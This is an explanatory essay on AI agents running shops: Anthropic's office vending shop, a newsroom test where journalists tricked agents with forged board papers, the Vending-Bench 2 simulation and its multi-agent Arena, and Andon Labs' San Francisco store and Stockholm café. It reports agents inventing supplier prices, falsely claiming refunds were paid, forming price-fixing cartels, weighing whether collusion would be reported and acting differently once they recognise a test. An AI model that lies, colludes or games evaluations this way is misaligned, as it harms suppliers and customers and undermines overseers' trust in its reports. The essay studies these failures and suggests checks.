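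The shop would never have handled the onions, so the contract would have been purely a bet on their price. It would also have been illegal in the United States under the Onion Futures Act of 1958. When another employee pointed this out, Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologised. Most human shopkeepers wouldn't know about that law either, but they would probably wonder why a customer wanted a snack shop to bet on onion prices.

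When an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that $10 was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius replied that the CEO would have to approve it anyway. The simulation had no thieves or wages, so an agent there could not have faced this decision.

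The CEO's appointment had been chaotic. Anthropic's overseers had let Claudius run a vote on the new agent's name, and an employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". According to Anthropic, a colleague claimed without evidence that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius lost track of what the vote was about and announced that Mihir was now the actual CEO. Petersson recalled that another participant claimed the support of every Apple employee, through Tim Cook, and received 164,000 votes.

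The two companies disagree about how this ended. Petersson said the human CEO resigned the next day, while Anthropic says the overseers had to take control back. In both versions, Claudius accepted a claim about who had authority because somebody made it confidently in a chat.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

After months of testing Claudius, Anthropic's staff were trying less hard to trick it, so the company lent the shop to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters could try the setups from both phases. The Journal published its account in December 2025.

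Claudius started with $1,000 and at first needed a person's approval to order anything. Later it could place orders of up to $80 on its own, according to Wilkins in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, an article for the technology site Futurism. Early on, it told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

Then the Slack channel opened to about 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged some 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", two hours in which everything was free. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, describes the argument differently, as an appeal to Claudius's "communist roots". Another staff member then convinced Claudius that charging for goods at any time broke the Journal's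 rules, so prices stayed at zero.

Claudius also bought wine, a live fish and, eventually, the PlayStation 5. A PlayStation costs far more than $80, so a person presumably let that order through. If so, the human check worked as the testers wanted but didn't protect the shop's money.

The setup with Seymour Cash did somewhat better for a while. The CEO agent stopped the free promotion and announced that it would wait for sales. Long replied with forged documents in which the board suspended the CEO's authority and all for-profit sales. Wilkins writes that Seymour Cash resisted a little before giving in, whereas The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that both agents accepted the documents without question. Prices went back to zero, and the test ended after three weeks.

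Reports differ on how much the shop lost. The Decoder reports losses of more than $1,000, which would put the shop just below zero, since it started with $1,000. Wilkins says the shop was about $1,000 in debt, which would mean it lost around $2,000. Even the lower figure is roughly five times what Claudius lost in its first month at Anthropic. The total covers both setups, so we can't tell from it whether the CEO saved any money. The order of events suggests that adding the CEO gave the journalists another agent to deceive.

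The Decoder mentions long chat histories as a possible reason why Claudius stopped following its own rules. That fits the 140 messages and the founders' earlier impression that Claudius resisted short attempts to fool it but fell for long ones. It is a less convincing explanation for the success of the forged documents, which might have fooled an agent with an empty context window just as easily. Claudius and Seymour Cash seem to have had no reliable way to check what the board had decided. The MacBook impostors and the voters for Big Mihir had exploited the same weakness. A channel that only the real owners could use might fix it, though a shorter chat history would not.

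A later test shows that forgery doesn't always work. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, before a conference. One used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead telling Vendo to treat a request as officially approved, and Vendo rejected it. The staff had also been asking for firearms and marijuana, and Petersson took the refusal as reassurance about illegal goods. Claudius had refused such goods from the start, so the refusal doesn't show that Vendo would have defended its prices against a forged board decision.

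Vendo had more trouble with ordinary work. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and rushed to order everything the night before the conference. These mistakes are much closer to those in the February simulation, in which agents forgot orders and were wrong about what had arrived. But the simulated agents made them while running one quiet vending machine, whereas Petersson blamed Vendo's on too many tasks in parallel.

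### Do simulations "only get you so far"?

Anthropic concluded from its second phase that forecasting how agents will behave in the real world is very hard, and that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far". This conclusion is well supported for the original Vending-Bench of February 2025, which was the only version on record for most of these months. Vending-Bench 2 came out in November.

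| Real failure | Already seen in Vending-Bench? | What the simulation lacked |
|---|---|---|
| "Nuclear payment" crisis | Yes, in similar language | A second agent to join in |
| Invented tool, team and inspection | Partly: imaginary executives | Anyone who asked questions |
| $50,000 of credit and a $1 car | No | Customers who could propose a deal |
| All-night talk of transcendence | No | Two agents free to chat |
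| Onion contract | No | Illegal offers |
| Job below minimum wage | No | Theft and employees |
| Human CEO and forged board papers | No | People who lied about authority |

It is less clear whether the evidence supports the same judgement on simulations in general. Petersson said in July 2025 that models behave very differently in real life, mainly because customers there could talk to the agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, which quotes him, says that AI bots played the customers in the simulation, but those customers were only a formula. Claudius's troubles therefore can't show that AI bots are poor substitutes for real customers.

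A simulated customer told to get something for nothing, by lying if necessary, would probably have exposed the weakness behind the free stock and the forged documents, even if its designer hadn't predicted the specific tricks. Backlund may still be right that real people are "out of distribution", as he told Latent Space, meaning that they do things no designer would think of. A designer would probably not have written a customer who offers a vending machine an onion futures contract, for example. But the conversations between two Claudes are encouraging because they reproduced a strange failure of the real shop without any of its details.

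Real shops have much the same limitation, because they test an agent only against the customers they have at the time. By December, the shop at Anthropic was making money in most weeks, but that record would have been a very poor guide to the newsroom test. The reporters used setups from the same project, but they had only just started trying to trick Claudius, while Anthropic's staff had largely lost interest.

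## A harder simulation whose agents lie and fix prices, November 2025 to late 2026

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025, too late to warn anyone about most of that year's real failures. As in the first version, the basic job is to run one simulated vending machine, but the people around the machine are much less helpful.

The agent is called Charles Paxton and works for a company called Vendings and Stuff, which offers it no support. It has one simulated year to make money. As before, it starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, now for a spot on Bay Street in San Francisco, so an agent that only waited would run out of money after 250 days. Andon Labs estimates that a full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, compared with a maximum of 2,000 before.

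The score is now only the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, so an agent with $3,000 in the bank and $1,000 of unsold drinks scores $3,000 instead of $4,000. The agent's instructions include a warning about this.

Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or offer one deal and then replace it with a worse one. Honest suppliers also bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can write at any time to demand a refund. Andon Labs also gave the agents better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

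### Old troubles, new reactions

Andon Labs took these troubles from its real machines, so the simulation can't count as a forecast of them. But the designers chose only what would happen to an agent, not how it would respond. Some of the responses had no clear precedent in the real shops, so each of those can count as a forecast of what happened in real shops after it was published.

It is doubtful whether Vending-Bench 2 was published before The Wall Street Journal's newsroom test began, since the Journal published its account in December after a three-week trial. The simulation couldn't have predicted the giveaways there anyway, because its customers buy according to price, season, weekday and weather, and write to the agent only to complain. Andon Labs' description mentions no way for a customer to ask for a discount, order a PlayStation or forge a letter from the board.

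Andon Labs knew from its own machines that real customers did more than complain. The refund demands may be the result of the customer interaction that Backlund had mentioned in August.

Refund demands test whether an agent gives in too easily, and dishonest suppliers test whether it believes what people tell it. An agent that believes a supplier's false claims might also believe a journalist's. But a shop owner would have to infer this, because the simulation never puts an agent under pressure from someone who wants a bargain. AutoVend, whose customers are drawn from sales records, doesn't do so either.

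### Higher scores, fewer meltdowns

The best scores roughly tripled in a year. The table shows selected averages as a share of $63,000, which is what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make, according to Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | just under $5,500 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 | 13% |
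| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 | 26% |

The Gemini 3 Pro figure comes from Futurism. The newest figure, for Gemini 4 Carbon, comes from a short report by the Chinese outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

The $63,000 may be a harsh standard, because the people who estimated it know how the simulation works and a new owner would not. The one person who tried the first version finished with $844. Still, the best agents seem to earn far less than they could. In September, Andon Labs' trend line for the best models was rising by $822 a month. At that pace they would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000, although a straight line through a handful of models is weak evidence about 2031.

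Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, almost $2,000 less than Opus 5, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5's lead of $245 over Opus 4.7 could easily be luck, because Andon Labs lists Opus 5 with a margin of $2,094 either way.

A simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees, so five runs cost about $4,050. That is about four times the earlier rough estimate for a month of the first real shop. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Sol gets 93 per cent of Astra's score for $104 a run.

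The meltdowns of 2025 have largely disappeared from the simulation. Andon Labs now finds that the best models use tools at a steady rate for the whole year, whereas even the stronger agents in the first version slowed down. There are exceptions lower in the ranking, such as Grok 4.3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, which lost 93 per cent of its starting money and finished with an average of $35. Grok 4.7 later averaged $10,537.

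### Why Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than 4.7

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than the older Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", which is more than Opus 4.6 had at the end of an average year.

Opus 4.8 also bargained badly, paying suppliers about twice what Opus 4.7 did. It often left its machine mostly empty. When it competed with other agents, it priced Coke well above their prices and kept the price there after sales stopped, which it described as "premium positioning".

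Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, the report that accompanies a new model, also discusses the poor result. One cause it lists is weak robustness against adversarial agents, meaning the model did badly against counterparts who tried to exploit it. That fits the payments to fraudulent wholesalers very well but explains an empty machine less well.

Andon Labs suspected that Opus 4.8 was reasoning too much. Developers can set how much a model reasons before it acts, and Opus 4.8 did better on "High" than on the top setting, "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. On Max, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 did on the same setting. The extra text filled the context window sooner, so the program had to replace older messages with a summary more than twice as often, and details would have been lost each time.

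This explanation is plausible, and it is an unusual version of the old argument about memory, because here the agent's own reasoning pushed out what it needed to remember. Opus 4.8's notes also fit the explanation. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in a run and collected a dozen overlapping files, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". But changing the effort setting changes more than the number of summaries, so a cleaner test would keep the setting at Max and enlarge the context window. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, scored about the same at every effort level, so the problem may be specific to Opus 4.8.

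Andon Labs subtitled its report "Better Alignment, Worse Performance" because Opus 4.8 behaved better than the Claude models just before it but earned less. Other models' results don't support the conclusion that honesty lowers earnings in this simulation.

### False quotes

In early 2026, agents in Vending-Bench 2 began to lie to their suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 told one that it was a loyal customer, ordering more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. In fact it had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier. The lie got it a 40 per cent price cut, according to Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings. The model also claimed that other distributors had offered it crisps for 50 to 80 cents and cans for 70 cents to $1. Inc. reports that Andon Labs said the model had invented these offers.

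Because forgetting can look like lying, Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when the model wrote the false one, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This test is sensible, and stricter than any that could be applied to most cases from the summer 2025 deployments. It probably misses some lies, because a model can invent a number without mentioning that in its reasoning.

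On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about what its last distributor had charged. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, so it reported a can of Coca-Cola that had cost about $1.20 as costing 95 cents. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda. It asked its supplier for $1.00, and the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. The lie would save $350 on 1,000 cans.

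Andon Labs' ranking rewards this kind of success. Negotiating good prices with suppliers is one of two traits that the top models share, and the published rules list no penalty for a false quote. A language model plays the supplier, and it may be more trusting than an experienced wholesaler, who can ask to see the rival's invoice or remember a customer who promised 500 units and never ordered again. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how well lying works, and so how often an agent that learns from its results would lie.

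Even so, the best scores didn't depend on lying. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quoted only real prices, and GPT-6 Astra, which led the ranking in September, never lied. But GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to a supplier. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and went on selling stock it had promised to withdraw.

### Refunds that never came

Opus 4.6 also avoided paying refunds. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and said it had saved hundreds of dollars. Some Claude models falsely told customers that they had been refunded. Opus 5.5 also refused refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them.

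This is the opposite of what went wrong at Anthropic, where refunds tripled after Seymour Cash arrived. A shop owner who relied on the simulation would have told the agent to be more generous to unhappy customers, but the agent in Anthropic's office needed to be less generous.

The newer models may be more inclined to pursue profit than Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, which ran the shop in 2025. The instructions also differ, since those in Vending-Bench 2 make the final bank balance the sole measure of success. Conversation could also explain the difference in behavior. A simulated customer's refund request is one email among thousands, while an employee on Slack can keep arguing, bring in colleagues and appeal to fairness. Running the same model in both settings would help separate these explanations.

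### The Arena

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored separately. They know their rivals are AI agents, though human names hide which model each one runs on. Customers almost always choose the cheapest machine.

The agent in the first Vending-Bench had no rivals to fix prices with. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel to keep prices up. Opus 4.8 joined cartels too, though less often. In one game it considered in its reasoning whether somebody would report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened to start a price war with rivals that charged less than the agreed price.

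Cartels are hard to keep together because each member gains by cheating. In a game from July 2026, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out within days at a profit. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

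Suppose 90 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. The number is invented, but the prices are from the game:

everyone at $2.15: 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 each

one machine at $2.14: 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 for that machine, nothing for the others

everyone at $2.14: 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 each

A machine that undercuts the agreed price by one cent nearly triples its profit until the others respond. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, describes how Opus's sales of water fell to zero overnight after Sol undercut it. Opus sent Sol an angry email but promised not to report Sol, on the grounds that it had competed hard without committing fraud. When Opus matched Sol's price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified.

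Complaints to the management went to an email address that replied to each one that the report had been received and might or might not be acted on. The management never intervened. In the United States, price fixing can end in prison. Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel because it was "risky and probably against the rules", so at least some agents consider the risk of punishment. Andon Labs could test the effect of enforcement by having the management fine every tenth cartel and counting how many survive. So far, the Arena shows how agents behave when nobody enforces the rules, and a real shop owner would probably see less misconduct.

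### Who won, and who cheated

Claude Opus 5 took first place in the solo ranking in July, averaging $11,182 over five runs with no rival agents. Some coverage nonetheless attributed the win to collusion. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, summarises an article whose headline said Opus 5 "colluded with rival AI agents" to win. In the July game against Sol and Kimi, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind Sol with $7,400 and ahead of Kimi with about $3,200.

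Andon Labs did find, however, that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, as TechFeed also reports. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave well across a wide range of tests and still collude whenever it has competitors, an email account and a profit target. A shop owner would care most about the tests that resemble running a shop.

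Claude Fable 5 was even more willing to collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to control the supply chain by making a rival depend on it for stock. It still finished behind both of the other models.

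In other simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten, so the result is at best weak evidence that Fable 5 colludes more. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. Andon Labs adjusted for this and found that the share of Fable 5's emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

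| Model | Average alone | Lied to suppliers? | Joined a cartel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | None found | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None seen | Yes, then broke it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | Not reported |

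Dishonesty has no simple relationship to profit, and a model that commits one kind of misconduct doesn't necessarily commit another. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, yet it calculated a list of false prices for a supplier. An owner who tested it only for price fixing would have thought it honest. Andon Labs cites the earlier GPT models as examples of scoring well without misconduct, but that description is too favorable to GPT-5.6 Sol, given what it did with its $2.15 agreement.

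Models also change quickly from one release to the next, so a forecast based on one Claude model can be out of date within months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran the office shop in late 2025, turned down collusion on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. A few months later, Opus 4.6 was organising cartels. When Opus 4.8 declined to cheat, its reasons seemed to be mostly about the consequences.

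### An agent that had read the paper

Many of these agents recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip one refund, since customers "are part of the simulation anyway". The customer was a program, so nobody lost any money, but an agent in a real shop might reason the same way if it mistook the shop for a test.

Fable 5 also made excuses that didn't depend on being in a simulation. Early in one run, it ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", with plausible deniability. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If it thought that nothing in a simulation mattered, it should have been willing to commit fraud too.

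Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. A simpler explanation is training, which could also explain why Claudius refused requests for drugs but gave away crisps. Developers probably give models many examples of fraud to refuse, and fewer examples of shopkeepers misquoting wholesalers.

By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 could recognize the simulation from a paper about it. 新智元 quotes it recalling from the paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, which is correct for the first version. It also treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and complaints as exam questions. This was partly right, since Andon Labs' public description lists supplier bankruptcies and complaints as features of the simulation.

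Despite this knowledge, Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, bargained weakly and overpaid by 40 per cent for identical goods. Andon Labs thinks risk aversion only partly explains the result. Fable 5.2 still made far more than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which averaged $5,422, so suspicion can't have been a complete handicap.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line that told the model the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7 per cent. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The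 experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Fable 5 used the simulation as an excuse to keep a customer's money, while Fable 5.2 cheated less when it knew that its behaviour was being measured. The difference may come from what the model thinks the test measures. Peralice's added line mentions behaviour, whereas the instructions for Vending-Bench 2 say that only the bank balance counts. An agent that took both literally would act honestly when given Peralice's line but do whatever made the most money in Vending-Bench 2. This is a guess, because nobody has tested it by changing the Vending-Bench 2 instructions.

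Anthropic measures how often its models notice tests, but says much less about what they then do differently. Its reviewers examined Claude Mythos 5.2, which is closely related to Fable 5.2, using signals inside the model as well as its words. They linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The complaint is fair, because a shop owner needs to know whether an agent would treat real customers better or worse than simulated ones.

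### Practice for a real shop, or play?

The lies in Vending-Bench 2 may not show how agents would behave outside it, just as bluffing at poker doesn't show that someone is dishonest away from the table. The agents have one stated goal, their victims are programs, and the management never punishes anyone. Some agents write in their reasoning that they are in a simulation. On this view, the cartels are good play and would be rare in real shops.

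*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that one of Andon Labs' founders considers the models different from people playing a video game, because it is less clear that the models can reliably tell a simulation from reality. Fable 5.2 suspected its trading partners of being fake. If it suspected the same of a real wholesaler, it would have the same excuse that nobody gets hurt.

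The differences between models also weaken the idea that the lying and price-fixing are only play. GPT-6 Astra had the same goal and never lied, while Opus 5.5 lied but refused every cartel. The rules of the game can't explain why one model cheats and another doesn't, so the simulation must show something about the models, though that may only be how each one behaves in games.

The deceit in the simulation looks like a useful warning that real AI shopkeepers could lie too. Asking for a better price is part of any shopkeeper's job, and an agent that has calculated a false price list once could do so again with a real supplier. It is unknown how often this would happen, and the simulation seems a poor guide because real suppliers can check an agent's claims and real authorities can punish deceit.

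Andon Labs could narrow this down by telling half its agents that the suppliers and customers are real people, leaving everything else the same and counting the lies. Twenty runs with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $2,080. But an agent that remembers the paper, such as Fable 5.2, probably wouldn't believe they were real. A simulation that continues from a real shop's records, as researchers tried in 2026, should be harder to recognise.

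An owner can take precautions before the answer is known. A simple program could compare every price the agent attributes to a competitor with the quotes in its inbox, and hold back any email where the two disagree. This check would have caught the 95-cent Coca-Cola claim. A person could review a weekly list of refused refunds in a few minutes. Price fixing is harder to catch, because an agent can match a competitor's price without writing to anyone.

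## An AI-run store in San Francisco and an AI-run café in Stockholm, 2026

Andon Labs opened two ordinary businesses to the public in April 2026 and put an AI agent in charge of each. Vending-Bench 2, the harder simulation, had been out for about five months by then, so this time both it and the February 2025 version count as forecasts.

A Claude agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access. Luna's one instruction was to start a profitable shop. It designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and communicates by email and phone.

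An agent called Mona manages Andon Café in Stockholm. It used Google's Gemini at first and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later, and it started with a little over $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for baristas on LinkedIn. It then screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune. The baristas brew the coffee and get their instructions over Slack.

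It isn't clear how much Luna decides. Thirteen days after the store opened, Luna answered sceptics on an internet forum in a post called *On Running a Real Business*, writing that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asked "the Board" for help when it hit a problem such as a broken checkout tool. But a clerk told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that it was "almost like I'm running the store", alongside an AI with a checklist, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Both could be right, because Luna does the ordering and the emails, which a clerk mostly doesn't see, and the clerk does nearly everything a customer sees.

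### Two businesses without enough customers

Neither business has made a profit. The store's balance had fallen to $61,200 around August, when Ynetnews published *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, and was about $60,000 when a reporter from the local news site SFGATE visited in September. The reporter, quoted by Slashdot, found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon. To buy a root beer, the reporter had to pick up a telephone receiver and convince Luna that an Olipop was a soda, not a lollipop.

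These balances probably leave out some of the costs. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Five months of rent come to $37,500, nearly all of the $40,000 that had gone by September. The remaining $2,500 could hardly have paid for the stock, wages and AI fees, and sales can't have covered them, because SFGATE found that revenue was far below the AI fees alone. Andon Labs is probably paying some of the bills itself, so the store's true loss is likely larger than the figure on its screens.

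The café took more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but less than $5,000 of its budget remained, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the early figures made trade look worse than it was. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reported 50 to 80 curious customers a day at first. By November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the AI fees matched or exceeded the takings, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). If each early customer bought something, purchases on most days had fallen by at least 80 per cent.

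As in 2025, the simulated and real results went in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into $8,018 in an average simulated year, while both real businesses shrank. This is probably because Vending-Bench generates customers with a formula, and they keep coming as long as the machine holds something at a sensible price. Luna had to decide what kind of shop the neighbourhood wanted, a much more open question than which drinks to put in twelve slots.

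The San Francisco store gave people little reason to come in. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) found empty front windows, no price tags, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Five months later, SFGATE compared the stock to white elephant Christmas gifts. Backlund and Petersson had chosen a vending machine for their test because passers-by would use it however badly an agent ran it, so the test left out the problem that has hurt the store most, which is attracting customers.

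### Eggs, gloves and bread

Mona, the AI running the Stockholm café, ordered 120 eggs in its first week of buying stock, though the café had no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of this in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. No vending simulation could have shown this failure, because products like canned cola need no cooking. Mona had to consider what its kitchen could prepare as well as what would sell.

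Mona also noticed that fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Canned tomatoes are obviously a poor substitute in a sandwich. Stock in the February 2025 simulation never spoiled, and the scoring valued unsold goods at their purchase price, so an agent there had no reason to consider freshness.

Mona ordered too much bread on some days, and on others it missed the time for ordering, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Backlund and Petersson had reported in February 2025 that agents in their simulation forgot orders, but the simulation was a poor guide to how much such mistakes would matter in a café. When an order for a vending machine is late, the machine can usually go on selling what it has, and surplus cans will sell next week. A café that forgets its bread can't sell sandwiches that day, and much of any surplus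 is waste by the next.

The baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". It held 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, nine litres of coconut milk and some industrial-sized bin bags. The napkins were a reasonable bulk order for a new café, since 50 to 80 customers a day, using one each, would get through them in 75 to 120 days. At ten customers a day they would last 600 days, but Mona couldn't have predicted that. The gloves are harder to justify, because they make 1,500 pairs for a handful of staff.

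Over-ordering also had a precedent in simulation, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying goods it already had in storage, even in its most profitable run. Hanna Petersson, who works on the café for Andon Labs, blames Mona's purchases on its limited context window. Landymore reports that she told the Associated Press that once an old order has dropped out of the window, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". According to the February paper, however, breakdowns in the simulation did not stem from memory limits.

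Her explanation is plausible for the missed bread, and for the gloves if Mona bought them in several batches. It doesn't explain the eggs, because that mistake was about what the kitchen could cook, not what Mona had already ordered. It also wouldn't explain a single order that was far too big. Andon Labs has the dates of every order, so it could check whether the earlier purchase was still in the context window when Mona repeated it. Meanwhile, an owner could keep a running list of recent orders in the AI's context window, which would help either way.

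When Mona noticed a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" asking them to cancel or change the order. Simulated agents had also written to suppliers in alarm, but they were usually wrong about the facts, while Mona was trying to correct a real error. No meltdowns like the ones in early 2025 have been reported at either business. Vending-Bench 2 partly foreshadowed this, because the best models had stopped breaking down in the simulation before the store and café opened.

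Mona had more success with officials. It applied to the police for permission to put tables outside and enclosed a bad sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. The café also passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Lukas Petersson's account in Fortune. The simulated vending business had no permits or inspections, so it could not predict how Mona would handle them.

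Willison objects that the police and the suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment, and that Andon Labs was using up their time. He thinks a person should check any outgoing action that affects other people. In 2025, Backlund had already picked outgoing email as the most useful place for a human check, which would have stopped the simulated agent's report to the FBI. So the simulation did point to a remedy that would have spared the suppliers some of their emergencies. Andon Labs seems to have decided that so much checking would defeat the purpose of the café, which is a fair point about the experiment but doesn't help the suppliers.

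### The employee who was late 17 times

The only subordinate in Vending-Bench was another program, which didn't need sleep, holidays or reimbursement. One of Mona's baristas told the news agency AFP that his pay was good, but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself, Nova News reports. Hanna Petersson said that Andon Labs would have stepped in if Mona had set a bad salary. In San Francisco, Luna forgot to schedule anyone to work on the store's second day, according to Moneywise's *'It feels dystopian'*.

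Luna's most publicised failure concerned a rule it wrote itself. According to TechFeed's summary of a report, Luna produced the staff handbook six days before hiring an employee who would later test it. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning and further ones to dismissal, but Luna then lost track of the handbook.

The employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the store 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The handbook required three within a month for a formal warning, so Luna had enough on record if three of the six fell that close together. Instead, it gave reminders and extra training for months.

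Luna also approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. When the employee announced another trip with nobody else to watch the shop, Luna replied "STOP". These details come from Andon Labs' account, as retold in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026).

In August, Andon Labs staff asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after the staff prompted it further and told it that earlier warnings existed, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. Headlines about an AI firing a human overstate Luna's role, because people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

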